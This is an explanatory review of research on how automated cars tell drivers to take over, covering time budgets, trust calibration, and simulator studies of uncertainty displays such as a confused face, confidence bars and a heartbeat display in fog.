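# Telling drivers why automation hands back control and how confident it is

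## Takeover requests, their reasons and how their effects are measured

Driving automation steers a car and controls its speed for long stretches with little or no input from the driver. The systems in private cars work only under limited conditions, and when those conditions end, the driver has to take over. The car signals this with a takeover request, typically a tone, a symbol and a few words on a screen. It can also give a reason message, which explains why the automation cannot continue (a blocked sensor, roadworks, the end of the mapped road). A confidence display can show, while the car is still driving itself, the system's confidence that it can handle the driving. Since at least 2007, researchers have tested whether these additions help by studying their effects on drivers' awareness of the road, trust and choice of response, mostly in driving simulators. AI systems that pass a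 decision or a task back to a person raise a similar problem.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, the engineering body whose vocabulary most of the field uses, sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the level on the role that the design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while using a system that requires supervision is still responsible for supervising it.

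At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls speed, but SAE International (2021) tells drivers in a chart that they "must constantly supervise". They are not promised a warning before they have to take over. At Level 3, conditional automation, the chart's instruction is "When the feature requests, you must drive", so until then the driver may look away, even to write an email. According to the 2016 edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), a Level 3 system can go on driving for at least several seconds after its request. However, a mechanical failure of the vehicle may require the driver to take over without any request, according to *Level 3 Automated Driving*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American car industry's trade body.

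Level 3 cars are rare, and the German brands that launched them have pulled back. BMW's system, which cost about €6,000, let drivers look away from the road on approved stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h. BMWBLOG's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that BMW dropped the option from the revised 7 Series because too few customers wanted it. Mercedes-Benz left its Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, as the Czech motoring site Auto.cz reported in *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* ("Drive Pilot was ahead of its time, Mercedes-Benz admits"). The American version of Drive Pilot worked only on approved motorways, in daylight and suitable weather, at up to 40 mph. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) lists regular deactivation among the things that disappointed buyers. Both makers are still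 developing Level 3, and the UN's technical rules now allow it at up to 130 km/h in countries that have written those rules into national law.

This history affects how widely the experimental results apply. Many of the experiments simulated driving at 100 km/h or more, well above the speeds at which the first German systems worked. Many of the drivers who now receive messages about the limits of automation are using Level 2 systems and should already have been watching the road.

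### From the request to manual control

A driver might be watching a video while the car holds 70 mph on a motorway. The automation detects a stationary vehicle in its lane that it cannot handle, and issues a takeover request seven seconds before the car would reach it. The driver looks up, puts hands on the wheel and moves a foot to a pedal. The driver then has the harder task of finding out what is wrong, checking the mirrors and choosing between braking and changing lane. Takeover time runs from the request to the first deliberate input to the wheel or a pedal. After that input, the driver completes the manoeuvre, and speed and lane position gradually settle.

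The seven seconds are the time budget. At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres every second, so the budget amounts to about 219 metres of road. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, cite an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across earlier studies. A driver who takes that long uses up 85 metres before doing anything to the car's path, and has 134 metres, or 4.3 seconds, left. The review writes the relation as a sum:

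time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the margin a designer adds for the manoeuvre, for time pressure and for errors in predicting how quickly the driver will take over. Those errors can be large, since mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across the studies behind the 2.72-second average. Takeover times also typically have a long tail on the slow side, so a time budget based on the mean is too short for many drivers.

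Seven seconds is the most common takeover time budget for distracted drivers in the literature, but it is more a convention than a finding. A 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues helped to establish it, yet Liang and colleagues note that Gold's group saw low awareness of the surroundings even with seven seconds. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds across studies. Speed matters too, since a car travelling at 60 km/h covers only 117 metres in seven seconds. A budget can also be too long, because a driver who looks up too early and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and not respond.

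In the review, the time drivers need to get physically ready, with hands on the wheel, changes little from one scenario to another. This suggests that much of the variation in takeover time comes from how long drivers take to work out what is going on. A message giving the reason for the takeover might shorten that step, but it might also lengthen it, because a spoken sentence of eight words takes around three seconds, longer than the average driver in these studies needs to start acting.

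### Why the automation hands back control

A takeover request can have many causes. They differ in whether a driver who looks up can see them and in how far ahead the car can detect them, and both differences affect what a message can add.

| Cause | Can the driver see it? | How early can the car detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| End of the mapped or approved road | No, the road looks the same | Minutes ahead, from the map |
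| Nightfall, for a system limited to daylight | Yes, but not the exact cut-off | Hours ahead, from the clock |
| Roadworks | Yes, once close | Well ahead if they are in the traffic data, otherwise only at sensor range |
| Fog | Yes | Gradually, as visibility falls |
| Stationary vehicle in the lane | Yes | Seconds ahead |
| Failed sensor | No | Often only when it fails |

Telling drivers the reason for a takeover request seems most useful when they can't see that reason for themselves. At the end of the mapped road, for example, a driver who looks up sees a clear motorway and no sign of trouble. A stationary vehicle is visible through the windscreen, and a written message competes with it for the driver's visual attention. Fog falls between these cases. Drivers can see it but may not connect it with the request, because not everyone knows that water droplets scatter the pulses of lidar, the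 laser ranging that many of these systems depend on.

When a car detects a limit early, its designers can also choose when it tells the driver. For example, a car that will leave its mapped area in four minutes can warn the driver now instead of at the last moment. UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for Level 3 cars, makes a similar distinction in its definitions of planned and unplanned events.

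Messages also differ in content. They can give the reason control is coming back ("Front sensor blocked"), the action to take ("Brake" or "change to the right-hand lane"), or how sure the system is that it can cope ("Confidence 40%"). None of these can replace another. A driver told that a sensor is blocked still has to choose between braking and steering, and a driver told to change lane may do so without checking that the lane is free. A confidence figure gives neither a cause nor an action, and the level at which a driver should step in has to be decided separately. However, it can be shown before any request, while the driver still has time to look around. When an experiment adds several kinds of content at once, researchers cannot tell which of them made the difference.

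### Awareness and trust

Most studies in this field are based on the reasoning that a message changes drivers' trust, trust changes where they look, and where they look determines how much they know when they have to act. The terms used in this reasoning come from two older bodies of theory.

Situation awareness, in the psychologist Mica Endsley's model, has three levels: perceiving what is around, comprehending it, and projecting what will happen next. The simulator scenario in *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, illustrates all three in a few seconds of driving. A vehicle stands still in the driver's lane while another car is overtaking on the right. A driver who has noticed both vehicles has reached the level of perception, but could still swerve into the overtaking car. Comprehension means realising that the lane ahead is blocked and that the overtaking car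 is currently in the way of going round. Projection means judging that the overtaking car will soon have passed, leaving a gap before the driver's own car reaches the stationary vehicle.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes misuse, where people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, where people reject what it can do. In its account, appropriate trust avoids both and has three properties.

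Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Drivers trust the system too much if they keep watching a film in heavy rain when rain often makes it fail, and too little if they never take their eyes off the road on a clear, mapped motorway, where a Level 3 system rarely needs them to take over.

Resolution is how finely a driver's trust varies with the car's capability. A driver with good resolution trusts the car a little less in mist and much less in thick fog, rather than trusting it equally in both.

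Specificity is how far drivers distinguish between parts of a system when they trust it. A driver has specific trust if they rely on the car to stay in its lane but not to spot a stationary vehicle in that lane. The confidence displays in most experiments give one figure for the whole system, which can improve resolution but doesn't obviously improve specificity.

### Takeover time and takeover quality

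The literature separates how soon drivers act from how well they act. In *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020), takeover timeliness is the time to the first sign of a manoeuvre, and takeover quality covers many measures, including acceleration, steering, lane position, time to collision and crashes.

Two studies can report different takeover times for identical behaviour because researchers end the measurement at different points. Some end it when the driver's hands return to the wheel. In their review, Liang and colleagues end it at the driver's first conscious input, which experimenters usually define as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or moving the brake pedal by more than 10% of its travel.

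Minimum time to collision measures how close the driver came to a crash. Time to collision is the distance to the other vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, and the minimum is its lowest value during the manoeuvre. A driver who holds 70 mph and leaves the lane 80 metres short of a stationary vehicle has a minimum of about 2.6 seconds. A higher minimum is safer, but drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, according to Radlmayr and colleagues, whom the review cites. When calculated for the vehicle ahead, the measure also doesn't account for the risk of a collision with the vehicle behind.

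Peak acceleration partly measures that harshness. A high sideways peak reflects a swerve, and a high lengthways peak reflects hard braking. Lower values usually mean a smoother takeover, although a driver with too little distance left to brake gently may be right to brake as hard as the car can.

Suppose two drivers get the seven-second request described above. One steers after 1.5 seconds without checking the mirror and forces the overtaking car to brake. The other checks first and steers after three seconds, once the overtaking car has passed, with four seconds and 125 metres left. The first driver scores better on takeover time. If the experimenter records time to collision only for the stationary vehicle, the first driver may score better on that measure too.

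In experiments, drivers who take over quickly do not always take over well. In 2013, Gold and colleagues found that drivers given five seconds to take over acted after 2.10 seconds on average, while those given seven acted after 2.89, yet they recommended allowing at least seven seconds. Time pressure speeds people up and tends to make them overreact. However, Clark and Feng found in 2017 that drivers responded slightly faster when given 7.5 seconds than when given 4.5.

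Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studied what might explain the split. Fifty-seven drivers each went through nine simulated takeovers with a seven-second time budget, and 466 takeovers were usable. Higher situation awareness was associated with faster responses, while takeover quality depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can manage and what the situation demands. If that holds up, a message could improve awareness and still worsen the takeover by using up attention. The result calls for some caution because it comes from models that predict performance, not from an experiment that varied drivers' capacity. Some of the data also come from drivers' ratings after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone.

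### Measuring where drivers look, what they know and how far they trust

Kunze and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to measure the number of monitoring glances per second and the share of time those glances took up. They counted looks at the road, the instruments and the uncertainty display itself as monitoring, so a higher total has to be broken down to show whether drivers spent more time looking at the road. A glance also does not prove that the driver took anything in.

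To measure what drivers have noticed, researchers use the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT). They freeze the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask about the traffic, such as whether there was a car in the next lane. The score is the share of correct answers. Freezing the drive also disturbs it, which is a problem when studying an emergency. Kunze and colleagues avoided this by staging the same traffic twice. The first version had no stationary vehicle, and they froze it halfway through the drive. They left the real takeover uninterrupted.

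Many studies measure trust with a single spoken question. Kunze and colleagues asked participants how much, as a percentage, they currently trusted the system to drive safely. A longer questionnaire would cover more, but a driver can answer one question repeatedly without stopping, which lets researchers see whether trust changes with conditions.

Trust scores need to be compared with what the system can do, because a high score can reflect too much trust. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly with what the system can do. Imagine a system that handles nearly everything in clear air but little in thick fog. One driver rates their trust in it at 90% in both conditions, while another rates it at 90% in clear air and 40% in fog. The first driver has the higher average, 90% against 65%, but is more likely to be reading when the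 sensors fail in fog. A display that raised the second driver's rating in fog to 90% would make that driver's trust less well calibrated.

Even the second driver's 40% is hard to judge on its own, because nobody has established what failure rate should correspond to 40% trust. Percentage ratings are better evidence of resolution (whether trust rises and falls with the system's capability) than of strict calibration.

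## Early displays of automation limits and uncertainty, 2007 to 2013

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car a set distance behind the vehicle in front by working the accelerator and brakes, while the driver steers. In the early 2000s these systems could brake only gently, and heavy rain could hide the vehicle ahead from their radar. Many drivers expected the systems to do more than they could. In a 1995 experiment by Nilsson, drivers approached a queue of stopped traffic without intervening because they believed the system would deal with it. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tried to prevent such mistakes by showing the system's limits throughout the drive, rather than sounding an alarm once the system had reached them. They knew of no earlier research on how to show drivers these limits. Their paper went online in 2006 and into print in 2007.

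### A shape that showed the limits of cruise control

The display was a yellow shape on a seven-inch dashboard screen, and three measurements changed its position and size:

- Its vertical position followed the time headway, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the driver's own speed. The shape sank as the headway shrank.
- Its height followed the inverse of time to collision, so the shape grew taller as a crash came closer.
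- Its width followed the difference in speed between the two vehicles.

The display showed a triangle, like a yield sign, while the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead or matching its speed. The triangle became a trapezoid when the vehicle ahead pulled away. Dashed lines marked the limits of the cruise control, which was designed to hold a headway of 1.5 seconds and could brake at no more than 0.28 g, a third of the car's full braking power. If the triangle spread past the lines, the system was already braking as hard as it could.

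Braking in ordinary traffic can exceed that limit. In the hardest braking events of the experiment, the vehicle ahead slowed by about 16 mph in one second. At 0.28 g, the car behind needs about 2.7 seconds to slow by the same amount, and the gap shrinks in the meantime.

As the rain got heavier, the display's yellow faded and then turned grey to show that the radar was becoming less reliable. When the radar lost the vehicle ahead altogether, the shape froze, then jumped to the right place once the signal returned.

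Twenty-four drivers tried the system in a simulator, some with the display and some without. Each completed four 20-minute drives, two under manual control and two with cruise control they could switch on and off as they liked. In the rain drives, the radar lost the vehicle ahead for up to 5.3 seconds at a time, and the car sped up towards 55 mph as it would on a clear road. In the traffic drives, the vehicle ahead repeatedly braked harder than the system could. A driver who never switched the system off would meet 44 failures in one drive. The failures grew worse towards the middle of each spell of rain or traffic and then eased.

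In traffic, drivers with the display braked more often when the system reached its limit. They braked at a headway of about 1.5 seconds whether the failure was mild or severe, while drivers without the display reacted later as the failures got worse. The drivers without it had five collisions and those with it had none. Seppelt and Lee report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.025), but five collisions are very few. If the display had no effect and each collision was equally likely in either group, all five would fall in the same group one time in sixteen.

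The display had less effect on how much drivers used the system. Seppelt and Lee measured reliance as the share of time that drivers left the cruise control on. Reliance fell as the failures got worse, in both rain and traffic, with or without the display. Between failures, drivers left the system on about two-thirds of the time, with no reliable difference between those who had the display and those who did not. The display seems to have changed how drivers stopped relying on the system. Seppelt and Lee sorted 163 interventions into eight types. One type consisted mainly of drivers in traffic who stepped in before the hardest braking began, and drivers with the display accounted for eight of its ten traffic cases. That is suggestive, but the groups did not differ reliably in their overall split between safe and unsafe interventions.

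When the radar failed in rain, the display brought no measurable benefit. One likely reason is that drivers had little need of it, because they could see and hear the rain. Many also switched the cruise control off while the rain was still light, so the two groups together braked only 46 times during radar failures. Seppelt, Lees and Lee (2005), in *Driver Distraction and Reliance*, had already found that drivers relied on cruise control less in rain than in traffic. Seppelt and Lee also fault their own design because the fading colour made it harder to notice that the shape had frozen, which was the sign that the radar had failed.

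The colour was also the only part of the display that showed uncertainty. Drivers could check the triangle's distances and speeds against the vehicle ahead, but they could not check the colour in the same way, because rain makes a radar failure more likely but drivers cannot tell from it when one will happen.

The constantly moving shape apparently did not distract drivers. During the drives, people listened to descriptions of restaurants and answered questions about them. In rain, those with the display responded in 2.86 seconds on average, compared with 4.06 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate. However, listening leaves the eyes free, so drivers who are reading or watching a film might not do as well.

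The instructions may have made the display seem more helpful than it was. Seppelt and Lee told everyone to hold a headway of 1.5 seconds and paid a bonus of up to $5 for doing so. They argue that this did not favour the display because both groups had the same instruction, but only one group had a screen with a line at 1.5 seconds, even if nobody explained what the line meant. Failures were also far more frequent than on real roads. Seppelt and Lee suggest that the display would help more when failures are rare, since people who are used to reliable automation stop checking it, but those people might also stop checking the display.

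### A face and a row of bars

By 2013, researchers were testing similar ideas in simulated cars that also steered themselves. The displays signaled the automation's overall uncertainty to drivers instead of depicting headway and closing speed.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. *Feeling Uncertain* (2020), an experiment with a vibrating belt for drivers, describes the symbol as an emoji-like confused face reaching out with open palms. In the 2013 study, one group of drivers saw the symbol and another got no information about uncertainty. All drivers used a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation while doing other tasks, and had to step in when the automation could not handle the situation.

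When the automation failed, drivers who had the face kept a longer time to collision, and so a larger safety margin. Some later publications wrongly report a shorter time to collision. When a car approaches a stationary obstacle at constant speed, time to collision falls by one second every second, so the larger margin could simply mean that drivers with the face acted sooner. Beller and colleagues analysed the margins partly with quantile regression, which can compare groups at several points of the distribution instead of only at the average. This suits a safety measure because the drivers with the smallest margins are the most likely to crash.

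Drivers who saw the face also showed signs of better situation awareness and knew more about the automation's fallibility. They rated their trust in the automation higher and were more willing to accept it.

Because the comparison group received no warning, a timely alert that did not express uncertainty might have produced some of this benefit. Heesen and Baumann (2013), in *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, made a stricter comparison, testing uncertainty information against conventional alarms in a simulator with 50 participants. Those who received the uncertainty information understood the system more accurately. Heesen and Baumann describe their trust as "adjusted", without calling it higher or lower. This suggests that drivers learn something from uncertainty information that they do not learn from an alarm.

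Helldin and colleagues (2013) displayed the car's confidence on a graded scale of seven bars, which filled up as confidence rose, like the signal bars on a mobile phone. The simulated car drove through snow, and the researchers split 59 drivers into a group that saw the bars and a group that did not. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster when they needed to. They also spent more time looking away from the road and trusted the automation less.

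In a Level 3 car, the extra time looking away would be a benefit, since drivers got more time for their own activities and still took over faster. But *Feeling Uncertain* classes the simulated system as Level 2, where drivers must watch the road throughout. By that classification, the bars encouraged drivers to neglect this duty. The faster takeovers are reassuring when the bars fall in time, but a Level 2 system can also fail without any drop in its displayed confidence.

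### Why trust rose with the face and fell with the bars

In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) note that the two trust results point in opposite directions. The experiments differed in so many ways that several explanations are possible.

The results may not conflict. A display that improves trust calibration should raise trust among drivers who trust the car too little and lower it among those who trust it too much. *Feeling Uncertain* lists both experiments as evidence for better calibration, but a change in average trust can't establish that. Beller and colleagues had the better design for testing calibration because each of their drivers used two versions of the automation. If the face improved calibration, trust ratings for the two versions should have differed more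 among drivers who saw it than among drivers who did not. A similar test in the snow experiment would need trust ratings from moments when the car could cope and moments when it could not.

Drivers in the two experiments may also have had different things in mind when they rated their trust. People can trust a car to drive well or to warn them when it might not. Drivers who saw the face knew more about the automation's fallibility and still trusted it more, so the face did not raise trust by making the car look infallible. They may have trusted it more because it showed its uncertainty.

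The drivers in snow also fit this distinction. Those with the bars trusted the car less but looked away from the road more, although lower trust would be expected to make them watch it more. Perhaps they had a low opinion of the car's driving but relied on the bars to tell them when to look up. If so, they had moved some of their trust from the automation to the display, and an overall rating of the automation would not show this. Asking drivers separately about the driving and the warnings could test this explanation, as could a trial in which the automation fails while the bars are still full. Drivers who rely on the bars should then do worse than drivers who never had them.

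The number of levels might matter too. A symbol that is either on or off implicitly reassures drivers whenever it is off. A row of seven bars is always visible, and five bars out of seven look like a shortfall even if the car is driving perfectly well. Suppose a car's confidence is at its maximum for 18 minutes of a 20-minute drive and slightly lower for the other two. The face might stay hidden throughout because the drop is too small to trigger it, while the bars would fall for those two minutes, so all the extra information drivers get from the bars is about doubt.

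People may also respond differently to a face than to a gauge. A confused figure with open palms looks like a partner asking for help, and Beller and colleagues required their drivers to cooperate with the automation. Bars look like an instrument reading, and a low reading suggests a fault. The two experiments can't separate this effect from the effect of the number of levels, because the face was on or off and the bars had seven steps. To separate them, an experimenter would need four groups to drive the same route with the same failures, each with a different display: a face that is on or off, a face with seven expressions, a single warning bar, or a row of seven bars.

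How the uncertainty changed over time may have mattered as much as the picture showing it. Occasional doubt that soon passes lets drivers see the automation recover, whereas in steadily worsening snow they see its performance decline for minutes. Seppelt and Lee found that, for failures of the same severity, drivers left the cruise control on less while conditions were improving than while conditions were getting worse. Drivers' reliance recovered more slowly than the system did. If trust behaves the same way, a rating taken after a long spell of bad weather will be lower than one taken before it, even if the car is equally capable both times. However, drivers can switch off a system they trust because they enjoy driving or expect a hazard, so reliance is an imperfect measure of trust.

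Data from Beller and colleagues can test part of this explanation. If frequent trouble reduces trust, the face should have raised trust less when the automation was less reliable. Comparing the two experiments can't settle the matter, however, because one simulated snow and used bars while the other varied reliability and used a face.

Whether trust rose or fell may matter less for road safety than it seems. Drivers handled failures better in both experiments, although trust rose in one and fell in the other. A designer who aimed only to raise trust would have rejected the bars, even though they led to faster takeovers.

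### What an abstract scale leaves out

Neither the face nor the bars told drivers what the car was unsure about. Snow alone can cause several different problems, and each calls for attention to something else:

| Source of the doubt | What the car might do | What the driver should watch |
|---|---|---|
| Snow covers the lane markings | Drift out of its lane | Position in the lane |
| Snow blocks the front sensor | Fail to detect a vehicle ahead | Traffic ahead |
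| The road surface is slippery | Take longer to stop | Speed and distance |

A reading of three bars out of seven could indicate any of these. A driver who sees it knows to look up but has to find the problem without help, and may look in the wrong place. Colley and colleagues cite a warning from their earlier research that abstract displays might obscure the source of uncertainty.

A combined scale also has to reduce several kinds of uncertainty to one number. If the lane markings disappear just as the road ahead clears, the number might not change, even though the driver now has a different task.

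The triangle in the cruise control experiment was more specific than the bars. It sank when the headway shrank and widened when the other vehicle slowed down, so drivers could tell what had changed and confirm it by looking ahead. Its fading colour was more like the bars, because it indicated only that the radar was less reliable, and it had no measurable benefit for drivers when the radar failed. This is weak evidence against abstract signals, because drivers used the cruise control so little in rain and the fading also hid the triangle's frozen shape. Seppelt and Lee proposed replacing the fading with a more pixelated image, but that would still have been a general signal of doubt.

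More specific displays take more effort to read. Helldin's later doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, tested ways of showing operators a system's reasoning and performance in several fields. The results suggest that such displays can improve performance and trust calibration, but may also increase workload and slow decisions. The added workload and delay matter less when snow thickens over several minutes than when a driver has seven seconds to take over.

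## A heartbeat display in fog: benefits and costs of continuous monitoring

The 2013 experiments suggested that drivers handle failures better when they can see the automation's uncertainty, but did not establish how much effort it takes to keep checking a display. Kunze and colleagues measured both takeovers and effort in *Automation Transparency* (2019). They also wanted a display that had several levels and still resembled a human reaction. Faces work poorly for this because people recognise strong expressions easily but struggle to tell slight ones apart. A heartbeat seemed more promising because people's hearts speed up under stress and heart rate can take many values.

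### The drive

The display sat in the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel and showed an animated heartbeat with the number of beats per minute. The rate rose as fog reduced visibility, from 50 at about 1,000 metres to 140 at about 90 metres, with two levels in between. Each time the rate rose, the screen turned red for half a second to catch the attention of drivers who were looking elsewhere.

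Thirty-four staff and students of Loughborough University took part, half with the heartbeat display and half without. They practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres and a takeover request, and then began a 20-minute motorway drive in a simulator. While the car drove itself at 70 mph, they worked on a tablet fixed to the centre console, repeatedly deciding whether a group of letters contained an S or a blue letter.

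The automation failed only once, near the end of the drive, because the researchers thought repeated failures would be unrealistic. The car was approaching a stationary vehicle in its lane while another car overtook on the right at 89 mph. Seven seconds before the collision point, the automation switched off and issued a takeover request with a flashing red screen and a series of tones.

Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), describes the same experiment in more detail. Kunze explains that the simulator software did not let drivers take over before the request, so a driver worried by the heartbeat could look up and get ready but could not start driving. The experiment therefore tested how well the display prepared drivers for a request. It could not test whether drivers would have used the display to take over early, or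 done so too often.

### Trust and attention as the fog thickened

Drivers who had the heartbeat display adjusted both their trust and their work on the tablet to the visibility, while drivers without it adjusted neither. The averages below come from Kunze's thesis, which gives trust ratings for three of the four fog levels.

| Visibility | Heartbeat, beats per minute | Trust without display | Trust with display | Searches per minute without display | Searches per minute with display |
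|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,006 m | 50 | 77% | 77% | 28.7 | 24.6 |
| 701 m | 80 | 72% | 63% | 27.8 | 19.6 |
| 396 m | 110 | 79% | 43% | 28.4 | 17.2 |
| 91 m | 140 | – | – | 27.5 | 14.4 |

In Lee and See's terms, the display improved the resolution of drivers' trust, but it is less clear that it improved calibration. Until the one scripted failure, the simulated car drove just as well in fog as in clear air, so a driver who saw this and kept rating it at 79% was not obviously wrong. Drivers with a number on the dashboard could also have based their rating on that number without feeling any different about the car. The search results suggest this is not the full explanation, because those drivers also changed their behavior.

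Fog alone had surprisingly little effect on the group without the display, although anyone who looked up could see it and Kunze had chosen it partly because novices would notice it. These drivers spent only about a tenth of their time looking at the road, and some may not have known that fog affects the car's sensors. The researchers told both groups that the automation could fail, but introduced the uncertainty display only to the group that used it. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from what drivers learned before they set off.

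The eye-tracking data cover the last 80 seconds before the takeover request, with 40 seconds of clear air followed by 40 of the thickest fog. Drivers without the display looked at the road for 10% of the time in clear air and 11% in fog, and at the tablet for 45% in both. Drivers with the display looked at the road for 14% of the time in clear air and 34% in fog, and at the tablet for 27% and 7%. In the thick fog, they thus looked at the road for nearly 14 of the 40 seconds, compared with less than five for drivers without the display. (The percentages do not add up to 100% because they exclude very short glances and the eye movements between one point and the next.)

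Looking at the road more seems to have left drivers better informed, though the evidence for this is weaker. When the researchers froze the simulation halfway through the drive, they asked each driver four questions:

| Question | Correct without display | Correct with display |
|---|---|---|
| Which lane are you in? | 8 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Are there other vehicles around you? | 10 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
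| Where are they? | 7 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| How fast is the nearest one, relative to you? | 8 of 17 | 9 of 17 |

In total, drivers with the display gave 46 correct answers out of 68, compared with 33 out of 68 for drivers without it. Kunze and colleagues report the difference as significant (p = 0.037), but their test treats the 136 answers as independent, although each driver gave four. A driver who has not looked up recently will probably get several questions wrong, so the true p-value is likely higher.

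Most of the improvement was also on the two easier questions. On the questions that mattered most for the takeover, the groups differed by only two answers about the position of other vehicles and one about their speed.

### A larger safety margin, but not a faster response

Minimum time to collision averaged 2.765 seconds with the display and 1.641 seconds without it (p = 0.032). At a steady 70 mph, a car travels about 35 metres in the 1.1 seconds between those averages. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only 17 drivers. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds, so the true benefit could be negligible or almost twice as large as observed.

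When a driver avoided the stationary vehicle by changing lane, the simulator wrongly recorded a time to collision of zero as the car went past, as if it had crashed. For those drivers, Kunze instead used the time to collision at the start of the lane change. Drivers who moved out early therefore scored better on this measure, even if they hadn't checked their mirrors.

Average takeover time, measured to the driver's first input, was 2.090 seconds with the display and 2.356 seconds without it. The difference was not significant, but the groups were again small, and the data are compatible with a real difference of more than a second. The display group started only a quarter of a second sooner on average but ended up with a margin more than a second larger. If these differences are accurate, most of the benefit arose after the first touch of the wheel or pedals, while drivers were deciding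 what to do and doing it.

The fog may explain this. The request came 219 metres before the stationary vehicle, but drivers could see only about 91 metres. If the fog stayed as thick after the request, the vehicle was invisible for the first four seconds and came into view with 2.9 seconds left. Drivers with the display had an average margin of 2.8 seconds, close to that limit. Many of them may have been watching the road and moved out as soon as the vehicle appeared, while many of those without it may have needed another second to make sense of what they saw. Neither group knew what to look for in the fog because the request gave no reason, so naming the obstacle might have helped both.

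The article also reports that the display led to gentler takeovers, but Kunze's later thesis found no significant difference. Peak sideways acceleration averaged 1.635 m/s² with the display and 2.450 m/s² without it in the article (p = 0.010), compared with 2.021 and 2.278 m/s² in the thesis. For the thesis, Kunze removed extreme values unrelated to the takeover, including a peak 15 seconds after the request, when the car had already passed the stationary vehicle. Removing late peaks could explain why the average fell for drivers without the display, but not why it rose for drivers with it. The thesis analysis is still the more careful one, and it offers no good evidence that the display made drivers steer more smoothly. In both analyses, both groups far exceeded the 0.3 m/s² that Kunze gives as the limit for comfort.

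### What it costs to keep checking

Drivers with the display rated their effort at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for drivers without it (p < 0.001). In interviews, those who had the display particularly disliked having to keep checking the heartbeat for changes. The other five workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The display did not seem to make drivers uneasy. Their frustration ratings were almost the same as the other group's, and their heart rates did not rise when the displayed heartbeat sped up.

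The eye-tracking data are consistent with these complaints. In the 40 seconds before the request, drivers looked at the display about 12% of the time, or nearly five seconds. This time replaced time on the tablet, because they also looked at the road far more than the other group did. But they were still looking away from the road in thick fog shortly before an emergency.

The display's drawback in clear air may matter more to people who buy such a car, since that is when a Level 3 system should leave them free to do something else. Even with the heartbeat at its slowest, drivers with the display completed 14% fewer searches than those without it. Kunze and colleagues call this difference significant, but the statistics they report do not show that. Their model's estimate of 15 fewer searches per minute applies at zero visibility, but the average gap in clear air was about four.

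In clear air, drivers with the display also checked the road or instruments every 3.6 seconds, while those without it checked every 9.4 seconds. Drivers are unlikely to keep checking that often. Kunze expects automated cars on the market to fail perhaps once in several thousand kilometres. If a car failed once every 5,000 kilometres, a driver who kept checking at this rate would make about 27,000 extra glances for each failure. Kunze and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study by Large and colleagues in which people who used a visual uncertainty display for longer periods missed changes in it. Owners would probably check less than the volunteers did, which would reduce the burden but might also reduce the benefit. This problem led Kunze to develop displays that drivers can notice without looking straight at them.

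### Confidence level or early warning

Kunze and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty leads to safer takeovers, and that several levels work better than a simple on-off signal. Their takeover data support the first conclusion in only one situation. About 40 seconds before the takeover request, visibility dropped from its best level to its worst, the screen flashed red, and the displayed heartbeat rose from 50 to 140, where it remained when the request came. Drivers with the display therefore had an alert nearly 1.5 kilometres before the stationary vehicle, while the others had only the fog to warn them. A simple warning light that came on at the same moment might have worked just as well.

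The search rates and trust ratings are better evidence for the levels, because they changed at each step with available figures. A single warning could not have produced that pattern if everyone responded to it in the same way. But suppose a third of drivers put the tablet aside when the heartbeat reaches 80, another third at 110 and the rest at 140. Each driver would be treating the display as an on-off warning, yet the group's average would still fall step by step. The published averages cannot rule this out. Even then, the levels would have been useful, because they let cautious drivers look up sooner than relaxed ones, which a warning with a fixed threshold does not allow.

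The red flash may also account for some of the drivers' attention. In *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head Up Display Designs* (2026), Seeing Machines, a company that makes driver-monitoring systems, summarises a 2024 study of displays projected into the driver's view. The study found that an uncertainty display on its own may reduce attention to driving, while interruptions led people to switch between their other task and the road. Combining the two looked promising. The heartbeat display did this by showing a level continuously and flashing when the level rose.

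The display in the fog experiment was also more accurate than a real one could be. The researchers set the heartbeat directly from the visibility, so it never lagged behind the fog or misjudged it, and the only failure came when the heartbeat was at its maximum. A real car has to estimate its own uncertainty, and that estimate can be too low. A slow heartbeat could then reassure drivers so much that they stop looking at the road. There was no sign of this before the fog thickened, when drivers with the display still looked at the road slightly more than those without it. However, they had used the display for less than an hour, and it had never been wrong.

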